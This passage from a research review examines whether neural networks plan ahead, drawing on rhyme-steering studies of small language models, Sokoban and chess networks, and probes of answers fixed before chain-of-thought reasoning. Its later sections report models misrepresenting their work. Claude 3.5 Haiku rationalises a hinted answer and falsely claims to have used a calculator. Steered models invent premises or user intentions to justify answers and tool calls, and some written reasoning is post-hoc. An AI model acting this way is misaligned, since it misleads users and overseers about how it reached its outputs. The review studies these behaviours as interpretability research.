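Éric Jacopin studied smaller models using a single consumer graphics card. In the first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B had a planning site much like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each token of the prompt in turn, he suppressed features for a poem's own rhyme and activated a feature for a different word. In one poem, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when he intervened at the last token.

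The prompt for that poem ended "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyming word. Changing the last token could therefore make the model say "around" immediately, which would work equally well on a model that improvises. In a correction published in July 2026, Jacopin wrote that what he had called the planning site was the final token of the prompt, and that later experiments had found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in either model.

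The same preprint reports that six other methods, including steering and patching, never made the target word the model's most likely next word. Jacopin concluded that none of the six could detect planning. The apparent conflict with Maar and colleagues may come from differences between the tests. Jacopin changed the model's state just before the rhyme and required one particular word to be the most likely, whereas Maar and colleagues changed it at the end of the previous line and accepted any word that rhymed. Jacopin says that counting only the most likely word was the wrong measure.

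Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), is more informative because the model has to write a whole line. He gave Gemma-2-2B three lines of a four-line poem and steered at the line break before the fourth. The injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but steering hardly affected the ending. With steering, 38 lines ended in the injected word's rhyme family, compared with 21 without it. Some of the 38 repeated the injected word. When Jacopin excluded all lines containing that word, no steered lines had the new rhyme, compared with 20 unsteered ones. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which ends in the poem's original rhyme.

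This result depends on how he chose his features. He looked for features that promote a particular word, and these may well make the model say it at once. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a later ending, so they were more likely to find features that affect words further ahead.

Patching avoids this difficulty. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, then copied Gemma-2-2B's entire state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The line-break states of the paired poems differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

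Even without patching, the model kept the poem's own rhyme in only about 30% of lines, which limits how large an effect patching could show. Patching the rhyming word itself in the same poems would show how often this method can succeed. Jacopin excluded Llama-3.2-1B because it rhymed too rarely on these poems. This single-author preprint still needs replication, although its result for the line break agrees with what both larger studies found in small models.

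### Comparing the studies

| Study | Models | State changed | Effect on the rhyme | Does the new wording fit the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word or line break | Last word: changed in all. Line break: mainly in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Yes in all, by the regeneration test |
| Ma and Rui | 14, with 0.6 to 70 billion | Last word or line break | Last word: changed in most. Line break: only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
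| Jacopin, patching | Gemma-2-2B | Line break | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, with up to 14 billion | Sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of lines at 8 and 14 billion | No clear improvement |

The verdicts "universal" and "only one model" nearly agree when results are compared at the same token position. Maar and colleagues counted a model as planning if intervening at the last word of the first line changed its rhyme, while Ma and Rui looked for a planning site at the line break. Both teams could usually change the rhyme by intervening at the last word. Both also found that intervening at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B but had little effect in Qwen-3 or Llama. The only other model that Maar and colleagues could steer at the line break was Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

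The choice between steering and patching does not explain the difference either. Ma and Rui repeated their main comparison with steering vectors and found the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B, but none in Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Steering did change the rhyme more often than patching. When they steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break, 85% to 95% of lines took the new rhyme. One likely reason is that steering enlarged the difference between the rhymes by half, while patching inserted a state at its natural strength.

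Jacopin objects that a multiplier of 1.5 does not mean the same thing in every model. The raw difference between two rhyme families had a length of 4.0 in Llama-3.2-1B and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B. This would matter if one model received a larger push relative to its hidden states, but the lengths alone cannot show that, because ordinary hidden states may also be longer in Gemma. Reporting each vector's length as a fraction of the length of the state it changes would be better. Jacopin's attempt to replicate the steering used a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the network, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and usually found it earlier when steering the last word.

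Prompts can make a larger difference. Ma and Rui redirected a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the new rhyme in 59% of couplets by patching the last word. Jacopin found that Llama-3.2-1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines when he gave it the kind of four-line poem his patching experiment needed. Ma and Rui's prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". This makes endings easier to compare, but it prevents the model from changing its opening words to suit a new rhyme.

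The studies also provide better evidence that models plan a sound than that they plan a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The two words rhyme, so a state that specified only their shared sound could not distinguish them. The effect in the larger model suggests that its state at the line break encodes more than the sound, but the test used one poem, and the steering could have changed the line's subject as well as the word.

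### A plan or a changed instruction

Even a model that improvises its rhyme may attend to the first line when it nears the end of the second. Changing the hidden state at the first line's last word may then change only the sound the model must rhyme with, much as editing the word itself would.

Maar and colleagues argue that if an early position held no planning representation, changing it could not predictably change a later word. This does not follow, because the early position might hold information that the model needs for the later word but has not yet used. Ma and Rui more carefully describe models that depend on the last word as conditioning on it throughout the second line, and do not call this a plan.

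The line break has an advantage as evidence because it is not part of the rhyme. If it controls the ending, the model must have moved information there from elsewhere. But this information could be a copy of the sound. Five heads that carry "-ear" from the last word to the line break do not show that the model has chosen "appear". Gemma-3-27B also does not always need the copy. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, it could still plan well, and it failed only when they blocked both. The line break can therefore change the rhyme, but the model can use the last word instead.

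The changed words in the middle of the line are difficult to explain as improvisation. If the sound at the end of the first line makes Gemma-2-9B write "sun and" because "rain" will complete the rhyme, then the state that records that sound specifies an ending and helps to choose the words before it. That makes the state a plan for a rhyme family, even though it also records a constraint from the prompt. Its position therefore matters less than whether the model uses it early enough to prepare the ending.

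Even when the new wording suits the new rhyme, the model may have chosen a short rhyming phrase only a word or two before the end of the line. Such a line could pass the regeneration test, since "sun and" strongly suggests "rain", but the plan would cover only the last few words.

### The conflict that remains

The serious disagreement is over whether Qwen-3 chooses words that lead to its rhyme. Maar and colleagues say it does, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it. Their tests differ in two ways. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and the steering, so that only the wording can bring back the rhyme, and they compare the result with chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep both in place and test whether the new rhyme is more likely after the steered wording than after the original wording.

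The new rhyme appeared only about 40% of the time, so the first line and the steering left room for the wording to make a visible difference. If better wording had doubled the odds of the new rhyme, the rate would have risen to about 57%, and Hanna and Ameisen would probably have noticed. Their strong multipliers might have disrupted the wording, though, while the gentler vectors of Maar and colleagues preserved it. A score above chance on the regeneration test may also reflect only a small effect, or one that comes from the subject of the poem.

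It is also unclear why so few models use the line break. Gemma-2-9B uses it and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, so size alone does not explain the difference, although Jacopin suggests that his models may be too small. The architecture or training of the Gemma models may matter more. Comparing checkpoints from one model's training could show when the handoff appears, and whether the model gets better at preparing its rhymes at the same time.

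One experiment could address the disagreement about wording. It would use perhaps 50 pairs of first lines that end in near-synonyms with different sounds, like "fright" and "fear", and would let each model write the whole second line. The researcher would patch the last word and the line break separately in Qwen-3-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and a large Llama model, then apply both tests of fit to the same lines. For the regeneration test, she would remove the last one, two, three and four words in turn, and let the model finish the line each time.

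If the model had changed only the subject, patching lines from "fright" to "fear" should create little preference for the new rhyme, because the subject is almost the same. If it had looked back near the end, the preference should disappear once the last two or three words were removed. If it had been writing towards the rhyme from early in the line, the opening words should still make that rhyme more likely.

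## Checking the methods on networks that play games and solve mazes

The disputes over rhyme are hard to settle partly because many different second lines would complete the same couplet. In a puzzle game, the rules fix the goal and the legal moves, and often only a few sequences of moves reach the goal. A researcher can therefore write down every step of a supposed plan and compare it with what the network then does. If probes and patching could not find a plan in a network that has to prepare its moves, their failure to find one in a language model writing a poem would be weak evidence that the model had no plan.

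Showing that a network stores a plan and showing that it searches for one require separate evidence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several whole or partial plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A driver who follows a memorised route has a plan but does not search. A chess program may compare thousands of continuations and keep only the first move of the best one, so it searches without storing a plan.

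### A Sokoban player with no planning algorithm

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play by trial and error, without giving them a planning algorithm or a simulator for trying out moves.

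Their best all-round network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of neighbouring squares. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries the results into the next move. Networks that reuse their earlier state in this way are called *recurrent*.

After training on levels with four boxes, this network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and its performance fell by only 3.5% when Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes to seven. They also made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before the first move. The networks then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, even though the board did not change while they waited and they received no new information. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with waiting.

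Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, and asked whether we should deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their results show that the network keeps computing something useful while it waits. But a rule of thumb that needed several rounds of computation to reach an answer would also improve with time, so the results do not show that any state inside the network specifies a later move.

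Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes gains time by walking in a circle near the start of a level. Each step carries a small penalty, so training should have removed this habit unless it was useful. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that making the agent wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circling. When they replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent's moves were unchanged for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the agent time to think.

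### Reading a route square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of the same design to find out what it computes. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never", and what the agent did in the rest of the level determined which was correct.

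Each probe read only the 32 numbers in the network's state at a single square, so it had 160 weights and little capacity to work out a route itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse. Probes that also read the network's state at neighbouring squares did hardly any better, which suggests that the network stores each part of its route at the square where that part will happen.

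A box is at A1 and its target is at C3, with open floor all around them. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The table shows which way each route would push the box off each square.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box: down or right | right | down |
| 2 | down | never | down |
| 3 | right | right | Target |

If the agent is going to push the box down first, a perfect probe would predict "down" at A1 and A2, "right" at A3 and B3, and "never" everywhere else. A1 is the only square where the two routes require different directions. That choice also affects where the agent goes before it touches the box, because it has to stand above A1 to push the box down and to the left of A1 to push it right.

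*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) followed the network through a position with two equally good routes. Both routes were already visible after an early round of computation, growing forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square were similar at first, but each suppressed the other until only "down" remained.

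A simplified calculation shows how a small difference in activation can decide the route. Suppose that in each round, each direction's new activation is twice its old activation minus the other direction's old activation, with values limited to between 0 and 1. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1 and 0.1, then 1 and 0. In the real network, slightly stronger weights for "down" broke the tie. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

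Bush and colleagues saw similar growth in many levels. Sometimes the decoded route led into an obstacle at first, then changed to a longer route that worked. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves more and more closely. This fits a plan that improves with computation, and helps explain why waiting made Guez and colleagues' networks more successful.

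### Editing the route

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's route by adding the probes' directions to the network's state. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Without intervention, the agent chose the short path. They added the probe direction for "never" to squares on the short path, and the probe direction for moving onto the long path to the first square of that path.

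Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long path in 90% to 99% of the first set of levels and pushed the box along the long path in 56% to 81% of the second. With random directions of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%. The random results for walking are surprisingly high, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. Bush and colleagues also had to repeat the edit to the short path at every step. But they edited only the first square of the long path, and in their examples the decoded plan then extended along the rest of it.

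These were small, specially designed levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on about 24,000 positions from levels that are hard to solve without preparation. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p/‖p‖²

Here h is the network's state and p is the probe's direction. If the current score p·h is 5, the required score is 30 and ‖p‖² is 25, the formula adds p to h once, which raises the score by 25.

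| Probe | Accuracy of prediction (F1) | Edits that changed the move as intended | Success with the best of the alternative directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |

The last column is fairer to the box probe, because the agent tended not to push a box into a spot where it would get stuck, regardless of the edit. In most cases, the agent also returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the rest of the board still contained information about the old route, since they had changed only one square.

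The gap between the two probes is much wider for edits than for predictions, but the low figure of 7% is misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later identified the parts of the state that carry the agent's steps. Changing these directly altered the agent's next move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe. They concluded that the probes had also given weight to parts of the state that merely correlated with the route. Steering can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction, even if the state carries a plan.

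### How the network builds its route

To find those parts, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's *channels*. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. For example, one channel is active at each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. They called 59 of the channels *path channels* because together these hold the route. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the rate of solved levels by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

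The weights between path channels pass activation from each square to the next one along the route, more strongly in a straight line than around a corner. Walls contribute negative values. When a route runs into a wall, these values spread back along it and erase its last part, so that another route can develop. In one large level, the route first grew into a dead end. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They also made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

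It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not, because they found no state that recorded how good each plan was. Their later results look more like search, since the network develops competing routes and suppresses all but one. Although it represents routes explicitly, they found no sign that it measures their length. Shorter routes have an advantage because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

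### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network receives one position and gives a probability to every legal move, without trying any of them. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens.

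In many chess positions, a player can recognise a good move without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where this would be difficult. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which left about 22,500.

In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its state should contain information about the rook's move, and that information is likely to be at h4.

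To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so the changes probably matter for deeper reasons than how the board looks. They then patched Leela's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

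In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This would reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce the probability from 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move back to that of the first move. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

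The square could matter without specifying the follow-up move, so Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe. Given the first move, it predicted with 92% accuracy where the follow-up move would land. The same probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that Leela represents the follow-up move and uses that information when it chooses the first. But they did not replace one follow-up move with another and check whether Leela's first move changed to suit it, which would have been closer to swapping "habit" for "rabbit".

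The evidence also comes from a narrow selection of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that Leela's behaviour varied greatly between the types. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move and the follow-up move landed elsewhere. In some other types, no single head had much effect.

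Cruz also used patching and probes to look for moves further ahead, and found traces of the fifth and seventh, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz reports that Leela considers several, and that altering the squares involved in one line often makes Leela choose another. This is some evidence that Leela compares plans, but it doesn't show that Leela assigns each line a value and picks the highest.

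Keeping only puzzles that Leela solved creates a more serious limit. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but Leela's final output favoured another. Patching and probes gave similar results on these puzzles and the solved ones, and a probe still predicted the correct follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy. The tests can therefore succeed even when Leela does not play the move that the look-ahead supports.

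Sandmann and colleagues noticed that Leela usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one, and suspected that its last layers favour safe play. When they steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. A preference for safe moves therefore seems to override the look-ahead in many positions, although in some others it leads to the correct move.

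### Working backwards through a tree

In a path-finding task, researchers can go beyond asking whether a later step is present and look for the procedure that finds it. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer on 150,000 trees. A tree here is a set of nodes that branches out from a root, and the model has to write the path from the root to a given goal. It receives the connections in random order, for example:

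3→6, 1→2, 6→8, 2→5, 1→3, 2→4

The root is 1 and the goal is 8, so the path is 1 3 6 8. This path is easiest to find by working backwards from the goal, as in the path-star task.

The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees unseen in training. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it works backwards too. It first copies the starting node of each connection to the position of the node that the connection leads to, so the position for 8 also contains 6. Later layers then move from the goal towards the root. If the path is longer than the network is deep, the model also works backwards from several other nodes at once. If that is not enough, it makes an informed guess.

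This procedure finds a route, but it is simpler than search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so chaining backward never requires a choice. Trees can also branch at every node, which probably makes the backward step easier to learn than in the path-star task.

A network can also carry out this procedure in its written output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that writes the path from the goal to the root, one node per output step. To give the path from root to goal, the transformer first traces the path backwards and then reverses it. Because such a model finds its route as it writes, a probe trained on its activations before it had written anything would probably detect no complete route, even though the model goes on to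 solve the problem. A study of graph search in language models would therefore have to distinguish models that answer directly from models that write out their steps.

### What carries over to language models

The evidence supports stronger claims about some of these networks than others. The Sokoban network stores a route that researchers can read and change many moves ahead. Leela represents particular later moves in certain positions, but nobody has read a whole game plan from it. The main finding about the tree transformer is that it has a method for working out a route, which it can apply to each new tree. Researchers could not have distinguished these cases with probes and interventions alone. They also had to examine weights or attention, which showed how the route was produced.

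Researchers also had a better idea of where to look in these networks than in language models, because each square on the board or node in the list corresponds to a particular place in the network's state. Jenner and colleagues could guess, for example, that information about a rook's move to h4 would be at h4. In a language model, no position in the prompt is reserved for the last word of a line that the model has not begun. If a method finds a plan in a network playing Sokoban but not in a language model writing a couplet, the language model may have no plan, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

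The training signals also differ. The Sokoban network received its largest reward for completing a level, so training favoured early computation that helped much later. Leela was trained to predict the outcome of a search, so training favoured anticipating what look-ahead would find. For a language model trained to predict human text, look-ahead helps only when it improves the prediction of some word. This difference may be shrinking, because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which was trained largely this way and corrects itself in its written reasoning.

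The lack of recurrence in standard language models is no reason to rule out short plans. Leela looks ahead without recurrence, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that was not recurrent. Refining a long plan without writing anything down might still be harder for a language model. The recurrent Sokoban network can revise the same stored route over many moves, while a standard language model computes the hidden state at each position once, and later positions can read that state but not change it.

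The lack of a clear goal is harder to deal with. A Sokoban probe has five possible answers for each square, and the agent's later moves show which was correct. The last word of a couplet could be any of dozens, and the model may be aiming for a sound, a subject or nothing in particular. The question of which word it planned may therefore have no correct answer, and a probe would then fail however well the method worked on the games.

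## Answers and actions settled before they are written

When a question has only two possible answers, a researcher knows which outcomes to look for before the model writes anything. It is harder to tell whether an internal state that predicts "yes" represents the answer or only information about the question that makes "yes" likely. A course of action is even harder to identify, because an agent can often reach the same goal by many sequences of steps.

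### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot compute this cosine directly, but the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the attribution graph, features for the hinted 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the 8 in "0.8".

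The true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, which also rounds to 0.8, so we cannot tell from the written step alone where the number came from. The interventions are more informative. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer suggested in the prompt, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new answer.

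Two other cases provide a contrast. When nobody suggested an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. It was probably guessing, although the graph could have missed something. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. Changing the user's suggestion made the model second-guess itself but never changed its final answer.

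The hinted case meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning because the hinted answer, 4, causes the model to write a step that leads to 4. Maar and colleagues argue that rationalising a suggested answer always involves both forward and backward planning, since the model must already represent the answer and the answer shapes the reasoning.

The prompt supplied the 4, so the model did not choose the answer it worked towards. This matters less than it would for a word the model could just repeat, because the model had to divide the 4 by 5 to get its intermediate step. A stronger test would replace the 4 with a 3 inside the model, leave the prompt alone, and see whether the model wrote 0.6. The graph does not show why the model attended to the hint. The researchers also designed the problem with a clear idea of what they would find.

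### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models had settled on before reasoning, without being given a hint. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each kind, they averaged the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They used the difference between the two averages as the probe.

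They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. To test how much the models' answers depended on their reasoning, they took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

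| Task | AUC before reasoning | Effect of reasoning on accuracy, in points | Answers that changed with an ellipsis | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Judging claims about sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
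| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest Gemma model from 65% to 90%. One would expect this if models work out these answers as they write.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than a random direction of the same size. But strong random steering also flipped around half of the answers, as would happen if the model were reduced to guessing between two options. The probe's advantage was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped the fewest answers.

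The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers provides better evidence about planning. Sometimes the steered model invented a premise to support its new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. These invented premises fit backward planning, because the text leads to the new answer. At other times the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. In that case, steering changed the answer without changing the reasoning to suit it.

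In a random sample of 200 of these responses, a judge model classified 47 as invented support, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as both false and illogical. So fewer than a quarter clearly led towards the steered answer, but the sample includes responses to strong steering, which made incoherent reasoning more common.

### Reasoning models and tool calls

Reasoning models are trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning before they answer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any answers. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write.

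Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different decision. They studied whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a weather service, in response to a request. Before the first token of reasoning, linear probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The researchers then steered towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new examples for each direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions flipped:

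| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it still noted that the request was about playing music, but then set the volume to 100 as if that could play the song. Two judge models classified the steered responses. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases where Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of those they judged that it had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

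These experiments show that a direction readable before the reasoning can influence the decision, but not that the early state had already settled it. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their direction from the state before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. Cox and colleagues applied theirs up to and including the final answer, and they acknowledge that it may have directly affected the choice of answer token. To test whether the early state settled the decision, a researcher would need to change only the last state before the reasoning. She could then give the new reasoning to an unsteered model and see whether it led to the same answer.

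The prompt also makes the answer partly predictable. A model is unlikely to call a tool when none of the listed tools is suitable, and a probe that predicts tool calls may be detecting that mismatch. A property that a probe can detect also does not always provide a way to control the result. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), linear probes could detect whether reasoning on an arithmetic task was correct, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently improve the reasoning.

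### Whether reasoning can overturn the early answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they reasoned. At each stage, they used a probe that could combine states from many tokens, an instruction to answer immediately, and a second model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether that reasoning had reached an answer. Probes that read only one token performed near chance.

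On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

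On the recall questions, a model may retrieve a fact early and then write reasoning that the fact does not influence. In that case, the early state predicts the final answer but is not a plan. On the science questions, the models often had no reliable early answer to write towards. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted substantially, which suggests that some of the written reconsideration reflects a real internal change.

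The replacement experiments by Cox and colleagues suggest that models hold an answer but will give it up. When asked to spot anachronisms, models rarely changed their answer if their reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis, but usually did if it was replaced with misleading reasoning. The researchers describe such answers as "held defeasibly". But the ellipsis test is weak evidence that the answer existed beforehand, because a model can work out an easy answer at the end. Some models never changed their answers to the logic questions under this test, even though the probes predicted those answers poorly.

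An early leaning counts as a plan if it shapes the reasoning that follows, even if that reasoning might overturn it. The cosine problem is the best evidence that this happens, because the graph shows how the suggested answer produced the intermediate step.

### A map, a goal and coming moves

A language model agent acts repeatedly and observes the results, so its plan might cover several actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The agent saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

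A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly from states recorded before the reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 76%, while a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal near the right squares but showed little detail about the walls. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal according to these maps. Of the agent's mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal moves on the decoded one, so an inaccurate map might explain some of the errors. Overall, the agent's moves still matched the real grid better than the decoded one.

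The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once, so that its later predictions could not build on its earlier ones. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from states before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from states after it. For longer sequences, the decoder was more accurate from states before the reasoning, where it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

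On an open grid, a shortest path uses at most two directions. A probe that detected only the goal's direction could guess between those two and get five moves in a row right about 3% of the time. Random guessing among all four directions would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, so it is a weak baseline. The decoder did better than 3%, but some of its success may come from the goal's position rather than from a stored route. The agent also had little need to store a route, since it could observe the grid again before every move.

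Patching did not establish that the agent used the information the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal states with states from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the choice of move only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Patching single layers at the marker tokens that the probes read had no effect.

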